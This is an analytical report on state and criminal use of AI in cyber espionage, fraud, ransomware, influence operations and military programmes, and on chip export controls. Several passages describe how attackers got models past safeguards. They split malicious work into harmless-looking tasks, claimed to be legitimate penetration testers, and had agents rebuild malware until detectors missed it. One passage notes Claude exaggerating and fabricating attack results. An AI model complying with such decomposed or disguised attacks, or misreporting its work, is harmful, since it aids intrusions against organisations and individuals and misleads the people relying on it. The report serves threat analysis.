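In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts as it found them. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), calls the group GTG-1002 and identifies it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

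The hackers built software that divided each attack into small jobs and handed them to many copies of Claude. One copy might map a network while another checked whether a password worked. Each job looked like ordinary security work by itself, and the hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate companies testing their clients' defences. Most of their tools were free programs that professional testers also use. The group's own contribution was mainly the software that connected these tools to Claude and tracked progress over several days.

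People chose the targets, then stepped in at a few decision points: before Claude moved from examining a network to attacking it, before it used stolen passwords to go deeper, and when the group decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a victim's database and sorting the contents by their value to an intelligence agency, while a person worked for five to twenty minutes. If a four-hour job needs ten minutes of human attention, one person could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once.

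Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, judging by the number, speed and pattern of the requests. This figure is hard to interpret. In the two examples, people supplied only about 3 to 5 percent of the working time, less than the 10 to 20 percent that the overall estimate implies. Time is also a poor measure of importance, since an intelligence officer may need only a minute to choose the target ministry that makes the operation worthwhile.

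The cover story worked long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Closing the accounts may not have ended the spying, because the group seems to have given other teams its access to some networks.

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The group had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle is probably smaller now, given how consistently the best models of late 2026 complete long attacks on cyber ranges.

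Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file names, that let other investigators search their own records for the same attacker. The company also named no victims and did not explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state. Outsiders therefore had to rely on the account of a company that sells AI, in a report that recommends AI for defence. Anthropic's later reports include many more technical details, which make the general picture easier to believe, but nobody outside the company has been able to check the 80 to 90 percent figure.

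### North Korean job fraud and theft

North Korea uses false identities to place workers in remote IT jobs at foreign companies. Their wages bring in foreign currency, and the jobs can give them the access they need to steal data or money.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes accounts that produced materials for what looked like fraudulent applications for such jobs. OpenAI could not establish the users' locations or nationalities, but their behaviour matched schemes that other investigators had linked to North Korea. Some may have been contractors, including people in the United States, who filled in applications and looked after computers for the core group.

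Two months later, Anthropic reported that some North Korean workers held jobs at large American companies even though they seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. Claude gave those workers a new ability. Their government already had trained programmers in similar jobs, so it gained more people it could place in them.

There is less evidence about theft. Google reported in November 2025 that a North Korean group had used its Gemini model to research cryptocurrency wallets and to try to write code for stealing from them. The news site CyberScoop describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably tied to North Korea, that divided up their technical research. One account might ask only about browser extensions and another only about setting up private networks. Viewed alone, each account would have seemed to belong to a programmer with an ordinary problem.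 OpenAI did not formally attribute the activity in this case either.

### State-linked operations in 2026

By 2026, AI was helping some hackers at almost every stage of an operation. The clearest state case is GTG-20006, as it is labelled in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). At least one of the people behind it spoke Russian, and their methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

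GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components. It also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what product the company planned to announce next. To reach individuals, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests' connections to its own servers, and used guest records to identify people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft published its own account of the hotel method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch, so Anthropic is not the only source for this part.

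AI agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

A second operation, GTG-10007, shows how hard it can be to say who counts as a state hacker. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. They targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search for unknown flaws in network equipment and security products while they were away. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Another set of AI agents collected American military publications and other material that Chinese intelligence would want. But the group's hands-on break-ins all targeted victims inside China,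 which is strange for a unit that spies on foreign countries. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not say that the government directed it.

The safeguards stopped some of this work. Claude refused nine of the ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware to use against people in Iran. It refused less consistently once the user broke the project into small, harmless-looking web development tasks. GTG-1002 had exploited the same weakness a year earlier.

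OpenAI's 2026 reports cover propaganda more than hacking. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two networks of accounts that posted against American data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October, covers a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. The Russians had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for, and that they wrote much of what it published themselves. A government can supply the money, patience and local staff that a campaign like this needs, but a chatbot cannot.

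### Criminals with the same tools

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. On 1 July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an attack it named JadePuffer, which it considered the first publicly documented ransomware operation where an AI agent did the work of the human hacker. The agent got in through a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications. Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026) lists the stages the agent carried out: exploring the network, collecting passwords, moving between machines, keeping its access and encrypting data. A week after Sysdig's report, Britain's NCSC warned that attackers would soon be able to run fully autonomous attacks, according to the website Assured (2026).

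People chose the target and set up the infrastructure for the JadePuffer ransomware attack, according to the security company NCC Group, whose findings appear in Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026). *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) therefore overstates the AI's role when it describes the attack as performed entirely by a language model. The attackers do not seem to have been very skilled. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that the operator had kept no keys for unlocking the files and had given no bitcoin address for the ransom, so a victim could not have paid, and paying would not have recovered the files.

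Two other lone hackers also found it hard to make money from their break-ins, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. One, helped by several AI models, broke into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. The other, in Ethiopia, hacked at least 14 companies.

Experienced criminals knew how to use what they stole. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. One affiliate also built an online shop for stolen payment cards. Several paid for little of their AI use because they ran their attacks using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

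A French-speaking hacktivist did the same for a month in the spring of 2026 while attacking European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a site where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic tracks the case as GTG-50029.

| Operation | Suspected operator | Organisations targeted | Known break-ins |
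|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful |
| GTG-20006 (2026) | Russian state-linked group | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| GTG-10007 (2026) | Chinese-speaking group, state link unclear | About 50 | At least 3 |
| GTG-50029 (2026) | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |

Few people would have expected one person to appear in such a table, but the hacktivist, working alone, got into a third of the targets, apparently a higher rate than GTG-1002 managed some months earlier. The hacktivist wasn't necessarily more skilled, since political parties and think tanks are probably easier to break into than large technology companies, and models had improved in the meantime.

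### New abilities or faster work

The hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used stolen passwords, phishing messages and equipment whose owners had not installed updates. None of their operations depended on a kind of attack new to defenders, but they required less skilled labour than before. Happe and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from earlier reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which attackers used language models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks.

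Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they organised AI to carry out a whole operation, and no longer for their technical skill.

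The recorded cases mostly show states doing old work faster. Speed can still matter a great deal, because it may decide whether a method works against defenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders take seven days to recognise a new piece of malware and a spy agency's programmers take 14 days to replace it. If the agency has only one such tool, it can use it for seven days out of every 21, or a third of the time. If AI agents can rebuild the malware in one day, the agency can use it for seven days out of every eight, without any new technique. GTG-20006 built its system to outrun defenders in this way, though Anthropic says only that capable attackers could do so "at least in theory".

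The search for unknown flaws is harder to classify. States have always looked for them, so finding a dozen possible flaws in a month is an increase in output. But GTG-10007 included undergraduates, and a small team could not have found possible flaws at that rate before. Anthropic says the group confirmed several of the flaws in its own laboratory, but does not say that all of them worked.

Many of the abilities AI gives a state-linked operator are ones the government already had. In one case outside hacking, a China-based operator who knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and, in the role of an expert, checked whether the deception was convincing. China has Arabic speakers, so the state could have done this without AI, but it would have had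 to find one who knew the dialect, had security clearance and was available at the time. In another case, a Chinese office that monitored religious groups used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams of analysts. These cases give some support to Amodei's argument that AI could remove autocracies' need for large numbers of loyal staff.

Anthropic concludes that the main difference between state and criminal hackers is now their intent, no longer their sophistication. This is fairly convincing about how they break in, but less convincing about what happens afterwards, when hackers' other resources matter again. Russia has an army that can use the design of a Ukrainian drone's vision system, whereas the person who broke into nine Mexican agencies could not make much use of that access.

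### What AI companies cannot see

A company can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. Suppose that 100 state operations and 100 criminal ones use AI, and that 20 of the state operations and 80 of the criminal ones use American commercial models. If the companies that run those models catch half of the operations on their services, they will find 10 by states and 40 by criminals. Their reports would then show four times as many criminal operations as state ones, even though equal numbers of each use AI.

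Some governments clearly use models that no American company can monitor, though the share of misuse that involves such models is unknown. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports, which OpenAI saw only because the user wanted them edited, also described a much larger programme with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

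In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs a local model on the service's own computers, so it was unaffected when Anthropic closed the consultant's account, and Anthropic cannot see how the service uses it. Other users switch between models. By October 2025, OpenAI was finding groups that seemed to combine several companies' products. In 2026, a platform that served virologists at civilian and military institutes automatically used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

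This gap is likely to grow. Until recently, hackers who wanted an AI agent to carry out a whole attack needed a frontier model that only its developer could run. Happe and colleagues cite research in which smaller models, which people can run on their own computers, achieve competitive results. A government that can hack with such a model has little reason to show its plans to an American company.

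The public cases may also come from the less careful users. Students, contractors and police officers appear often in the Chinese cases. China's best hackers may be missing because they use domestic models, hide their identities better or have less need of AI, but the reports can't show which. Western intelligence agencies hardly appear either. An agency that uses a model under a contract with its developer isn't breaking the developer's rules, so its hacking would not count as misuse.

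The published record can also overstate how much AI helps state hackers. Anthropic says it published its most notable and novel cases, so the average state hacker may use AI less cleverly than GTG-20006 did. The companies often lose sight of an operation once it leaves their service and cannot always tell whether it succeeded. People who write progress reports for their superiors also have reasons to exaggerate.

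Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, partly to collect its answers for distillation. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese armed forces, had uploaded surveillance footage of one person and believed that Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing it. Another worked with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. State users of Chinese models would not normally appear in an American threat report. These users did only because the Chinese companies had misled them about which model was handling their requests.

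Investigators who work from the victim's side can partly fill the gap because they can find an operation whichever AI model the attacker used. Sysdig did this with JadePuffer, and Microsoft did it with the hotel networks. But a break-in through a stolen password looks much the same whether a person or an AI agent entered it, and a careful state will try to leave no evidence of either.

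## How the armed forces of China, Russia and North Korea use AI

Armies leave more evidence of what they do than careful hackers, because they advertise for suppliers, publish journals for their officers, hold parades, and lose equipment that the enemy can take apart. China is the best documented of the three countries, mainly because its army publicly advertises so much of what it wants to buy. Evidence about Russia comes largely from drones that fell in Ukraine, and evidence about North Korea comes mostly from its state media and from foreign officials.

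A request for an AI system shows only what an army wants. The army has bought the system once it has paid a supplier, and has fielded it once ordinary units have it and can use it. The system gives the army an advantage if those units fight better against a particular enemy than they would without it. Projects can fail at every stage, so a thousand requests might lead to very few working systems.

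### China's doctrine of intelligentization

In 2020 Xi Jinping, who leads both China's Communist Party and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), described the PLA's modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, aimed at building a world-class military by the middle of the century. A mechanized navy has modern destroyers. In an informatized navy, each destroyer also receives the other ships' radar data. In an intelligentized navy, AI might pick out an enemy warship from hundreds of fishing boats and suggest which missile battery should fire at it.

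*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected to the PLA. Many of these articles concern the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Speeding up these steps is particularly important to the PLA because its doctrine of "system destruction warfare" aims to paralyse an enemy by striking command posts, sensors and communications. If a command post moves every few hours, finding it is useful only if a missile can reach it before it moves again.

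The PLA also worries about officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make their own decisions, deploy forces or deal with surprises. It calls these weaknesses the "five incapables". AI that drafts options for a commander could make up for some of them, so the PLA might gain more from such a system than an army with excellent officers would.

### What the PLA has asked for

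The largest study of Chinese military AI purchases is CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers picked these out of a larger collection with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text. They counted a request as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI or autonomous technology, so the total includes requests for data collection and virtual reality as well as language models.

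The requests are specific. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of text, sound and pictures in at least ten languages for making fake videos. Several concerned satellites, including requests for algorithms that would determine a satellite's orbit precisely enough to track it and perhaps to aim at it.

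Many of the PLA's requests concerned the sea. It wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, help guide torpedoes to their targets, and combine data from several sensors into three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. Detecting submarines is also one of the ways AI could threaten nuclear deterrence, although a torpedo that finds a nearby submarine more reliably is far from a system that can find all of them at once.

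One request concerned tests of how well various encryption methods resist attack. It mentioned MISTY, probably meaning MISTY1, a standard that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. It also mentioned a family of methods that does not include the current American standard. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the PLA wants to read old messages it has collected as well as new ones. If so, it is preparing for the large intelligence gain that could come from a newly discovered weakness in an encryption method. The tests could also help China secure its own networks.

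Most of the requests had small budgets, and the PLA often wanted results within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They think the PLA intended many of the projects as trials to learn what worked. They could not tell which projects produced anything useful, and many may not have. Because they saw no classified documents, their collection probably leaves out some of the most important programmes.

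Contracts are better evidence than requests because a supplier has agreed to deliver something. CSET also studied 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts in the same two years. The winners included 1,560 organisations, 1,222 of which appeared only once, which is consistent with the PLA trying out many suppliers. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties took eleven of the top fifteen places, but close to three-quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts were newer kinds of supplier. A Chinese company that makes good software for factories or banks can therefore quite easily end up working for the military.

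### DeepSeek in military purchasing

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became well known around the world in early 2025, and the PLA soon began to name its models in purchasing notices. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of these notices over about six months. The platform that published them posts around 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, so only a tiny share mentioned DeepSeek. That share may understate how much the PLA uses DeepSeek, because a unit can download the open-weight models without buying anything. The notices may cover only cases where the unit also wanted computers or custom software.

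McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several more notices from CSET's continuing research. Others appear in a November joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the committees' findings on military purchases.

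| Notice | Model | What the PLA wanted | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM, from Zhipu | A model for a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing and analysis of flight paths | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Servers for a command system | IANS |

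In undated notices, the PLA sought a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles and a DeepSeek model to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. The clearest link to hacking is a request from a unit in Anhui province for a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July that used the same two phrases and might describe a second range or a later stage of the same purchase. The PLA may have been preparing its staff to attack with AI, to defend against such attacks, or both.

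Some accounts claim more than these documents support. In its 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic describes DeepSeek models as "deployed" to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. McFaul and Bresnick also write that the PLA is deploying commercial models, but the notices they quote are requests. They acknowledge that such documents cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records in 2025 but could not establish whether all the products in them had been built.

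The committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees concluded, with "moderate confidence", that the unit and Zhipu were in regular contact, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

DeepSeek's models suit the PLA partly because it can run them on its own computers with Chinese chips. Private companies have won most of the contracts to build tools around the models. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its equipment mainly around processors from the Chinese company Huawei. The best direct evidence that DeepSeek is being used comes from aircraft design. In 2025, a senior engineer at the Shenyang institute who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using it.

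The technical claims in Chinese military papers are less reliable. One paper that Cheung and Lau cite says DeepSeek is about an eighth the size of GPT-4 and therefore small enough for drones, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Experts at a PLA artillery academy thought that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones, and that its V3 model was more compact but tended to choose targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and both have 671 billion parameters, so the experts may have tested a smaller derivative or misunderstood the difference. Neither full model would fit on a small drone. Chinese officers are clearly interested in putting language models on drones, but these papers are poor evidence that they have done so.

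### What Chinese units have received

The best evidence that AI has reached ordinary Chinese units concerns logistics. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage logistics information, and many articles about AI in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to make decisions faster or to coordinate many unmanned vehicles. An army invading Taiwan would have to move enormous quantities of fuel and ammunition across the sea, and AI might let it do so with fewer people.

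Those articles go up only to July 2025, and China has shown more since then. That September, it included unmanned forces in a military parade in Beijing. In March 2026, state television broadcast the first full demonstration of Atlas, a system in which one ground vehicle launches a swarm of drones, a second commands them and a third provides support. Footage in China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows soldiers training alongside robot dogs and drones.

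CETC, a state-owned electronics company, wrote in September 2026 that China was moving from small demonstrations of drone swarms to systematic deployment (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). The company also warned readers not to be too impressed by hundreds of drones flying together, because a swarm has to survive, understand its surroundings and make its own plans before it is any use in battle. A television broadcast cannot show whether Atlas meets this sensible standard, because the drones in a demonstration do not face an enemy jamming their radios.

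In May 2026 the PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned that some units did not trust their new systems and that people and equipment worked together poorly, as reported in The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026). *PLA Daily* said this could even lead to defeat in war. An official newspaper has little reason to invent such a problem. The warning also suggests that new unmanned equipment has reached some units, since soldiers would need to have the systems to learn to distrust them.

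None of this shows that China has gained an advantage. Its last major war was against Vietnam in 1979, so it has not been able to compare units with and without AI in combat. Exercises can provide some evidence, but the PLA does not publish the results in a form that outsiders can check.

### The shortcomings that Chinese officers describe

Chinese military researchers complain most about a lack of data. An AI system that recognises cats can learn from millions of photographs on the internet, but there is no such supply of recordings of foreign submarines or real air battles. The articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed propose collecting more data in exercises, generating artificial data, and using methods that learn from fewer examples. The United States has an advantage because it has fought several wars with modern sensors, while the PLA has to rely more on imagining what combat would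 be like.

A 2024 CSET study of Chinese defence experts' writings found further concerns about sensors, weak testing standards, and whether communications would survive a serious war. Chinese analysts also worry about backdoors in AI software and about an "information cocoon", in which commanders see only the information their system has selected. Recorded Future (2025), a security company that studied generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, judged that the PLA probably fears that foreign agencies will use AI to plant convincing false material for its analysts to find. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles and found high hopes for AI, but also worries about biased data, malfunctions and enemy manipulation.

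The newspaper does not discuss one important cause of bad data, which is fear among officers. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of two of the country's most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. This left the Central Military Commission, the seven-seat body that commands the armed forces, with only Xi and an official whose career had been in discipline inspection. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that frightened officers will report what their superiors want to hear, and that AI systems will then learn from those reports.

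Suppose ten brigades each have 100 working trucks but report 135. Planning software will then plan for 1,350 trucks when only 1,000 work. A more capable model might flag the figures as suspicious, but the army would still be 350 trucks short. A system that looks for ships in satellite images would not have this problem, because nobody's career depends on what the images show. As Lim points out, the danger from false reports is therefore greatest for AI that helps commanders make decisions, which is also the kind that could best make up for inexperienced officers.

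Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. Mentions of data fabrication rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. Well over 100 articles discussed AI and data integrity together, but none connected political pressure on officers to the quality of military AI. Censorship could explain this omission, since the newspaper belongs to the commission that Xi chairs. But new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned officers against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that false reporting happens.

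*PLA Daily* also insists that human commanders must make the final decisions. The number of articles stating this explicitly rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, mostly because the number linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. But Lim is right that this principle fits poorly with the removal of so many experienced commanders, since the army's official position is that AI cannot replace their judgement, even if Xi hopes it can.

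### Russia

Russia has been able to test its military AI in combat since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ukrainian specialists take apart Russian drones that crash or get shot down, so outsiders know more about the parts in them than about those in Chinese drones. But Ukraine's government decides what to publish, and it has an interest in showing that Western parts help Russia.

AI is useful to both sides mainly because of jamming. A pilot steering a small attack drone by its camera may lose the picture in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flies low and nears enemy jammers. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a tank on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the connection fails. This autonomy is modest, since a person still chooses the tank, and it needs only a small computer that can follow an object in a video.

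Some Russian drones may be able to choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. The agency found a Chinese minicomputer inside, built around a module from the American chip company Nvidia, and thought the drone probably navigated by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground. Investigators had earlier found Nvidia modules in the Lancet, another Russian attack drone. Investigators can tell from wreckage whether a drone has enough computing power to recognise a vehicle, but not how often it chooses one correctly.

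The best-known figures on the effect of such guidance come from the Ukrainian side. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need fewer than two drones per hit on average instead of nearly seven, which would be a large gain from a cheap computer. But these are estimates from people involved in the war, not results from a controlled comparison, and Russian drones might do better or worse.

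Russia also has a way to avoid jamming without AI. Many of its drones trail a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it keeps a human pilot in control until the end of the flight. Wang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that pilots still operated most drones in the war by hand, and that the drones did not coordinate with one another. So although Russia has fielded some AI-guided drones, they explain little of what its drones have achieved.

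Blocking Russia's supply of foreign parts is difficult because Nvidia's small modules are consumer goods and a drone needs only one, whereas a frontier model needs many thousands of far more powerful chips. Russia can also steal technology. In 2026, state-linked hackers copied the development software for a drone's vision system. If they passed it on, it could have saved Russian engineers months of work, though nobody has shown that it ended up in a Russian drone.

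### North Korea

Much of what outsiders know about North Korea's military AI comes from what its government chooses to announce. In March 2025 state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones that used new AI technology, and published photographs of drones hitting their targets. Kim said that unmanned equipment and AI should have the highest priority in modernising the armed forces. That September he attended another drone test and again called for faster development of AI.

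A photograph of a drone hitting a stationary vehicle cannot show whether AI guided the drone, because a skilled pilot could have hit the same target. North Korea has said little about how many of these drones it has or which units use them. The tests are good evidence of its intentions and fairly good evidence that it can build attack drones, but weak evidence that AI steers them.

In a 2024 study for the website 38 North, Hyuk Kim described published North Korean research on machine learning for war games, in which a program learns tactics by playing many simulated battles. Such research does not need enormous computers. A drone does not need a frontier model to recognise a tank either, since programs have been able to recognise vehicles in pictures for years. North Korea's lack of an AI industry is therefore less of an obstacle to attack drones than it would be to the most advanced hacking.

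Russia can give North Korea combat experience and manufacturing help, which are harder to download. North Korean soldiers fought for Russia in its Kursk region from late 2024, where they faced Ukrainian drones and suffered heavy losses. Survivors could teach others how drones find soldiers and which methods of hiding from them work. In June 2025 Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, said Russia had agreed to help North Korea start producing long-range attack drones of the Shahed type, an Iranian design that Russia makes in large numbers. Budanov's claim comes from a country at war with Russia, and an agreement to help does not show that production has begun.

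Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging military knowledge, and expect wars like the one in Ukraine to spread AI methods that have worked in battle. If Russia shared guidance software that its own drones had used, North Korea could skip much of the trial and error. North Korea's only certain gain so far is experience of drone warfare, most of it without AI.

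### The United States as a comparison

In the United States, which has the leading models, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces on 9 January 2026 to become "AI-first". His memorandum set a goal of giving them the latest models within 30 days of public release, and set up seven leading projects. One is to use AI agents in planning campaigns and carrying out strikes, and another is to turn intelligence into new weapons within hours. That speed could work for software or for the settings of a jammer, but factories cannot build missiles that quickly. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users want.

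The 30-day goal matters because meeting it would turn the American lead in AI models into a lead in the AI that soldiers use. If Chinese models were six months behind American ones and a PLA supplier took another three to six months to deliver a system, Chinese units would have models nine to twelve months behind the frontier, while American units would be one month behind. China could shorten its delay considerably by putting each new open-weight model into systems it had already bought. The one-month American delay is only a target, and as critics at Los Alamos argued in 2025, the US military has often been slow to adopt AI.

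American forces had started well before the memorandum. Their Maven Smart System gathers pictures and other data from satellites, drones and other sensors, and helps staff identify possible targets. Probasco reported in an earlier study (2024) that one army corps using Maven could match the performance of the targeting staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of around 2,000. The comparison may not be fair, because it relies on exercises and on the corps's own assessment. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced that its staff would also get real-time information from the social network X (DefenseScoop, 2025).

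*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Developers and the Pentagon have since argued about what limits a company may set on such uses. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted that Chinese military commentary on how the United States uses AI in wartime increased that spring.

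The United States has clearly fielded AI, and on a larger scale than the public evidence shows for China, Russia or North Korea. It is harder to say how much AI has helped it in battle. American aircraft, special forces and intelligence were already far superior to Venezuela's, so the raid might well have succeeded without a language model. A war between two countries with similar weapons would be a better test. The war between Russia and Ukraine is the only one of that kind in which both sides use AI heavily, and cheap guidance computers have so far mattered more in it than frontier models.

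## How well limits on chips, copying and theft hold states back

A frontier model is much harder to get than a drone's guidance computer. A government that wants a frontier model can get chips and train its own, copy a foreign model by distillation, or steal the weights. The United States and its AI companies have tried to block all three routes and have partly succeeded on each.

### What the chip rules cover

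The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. It first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. The controls also apply to foreign companies, because nearly every advanced chip depends on American technology in its design or manufacture.

Sellers need a licence to send these chips to any of the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, North Korea and Russia. In January 2026 the government made it easier to get a licence for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is still powerful but no longer the company's best. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half of what its maker ships to American customers, and requires the buyer to keep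 unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, calculated that China could buy almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent within this cap, after paying what amounts to a 25 percent export fee.

The owner of a data centre can rent out its chips over the internet, so a company in Shanghai can train a model on machines in Malaysia without importing anything. In May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Renting from somebody else was the easier way round the controls because, as Anthropic complained that month, American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The US government tightened the rules on remote use in November.

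The new rule requires a licence when a seller knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in an embargoed country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), American companies' own data centres in those five countries are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

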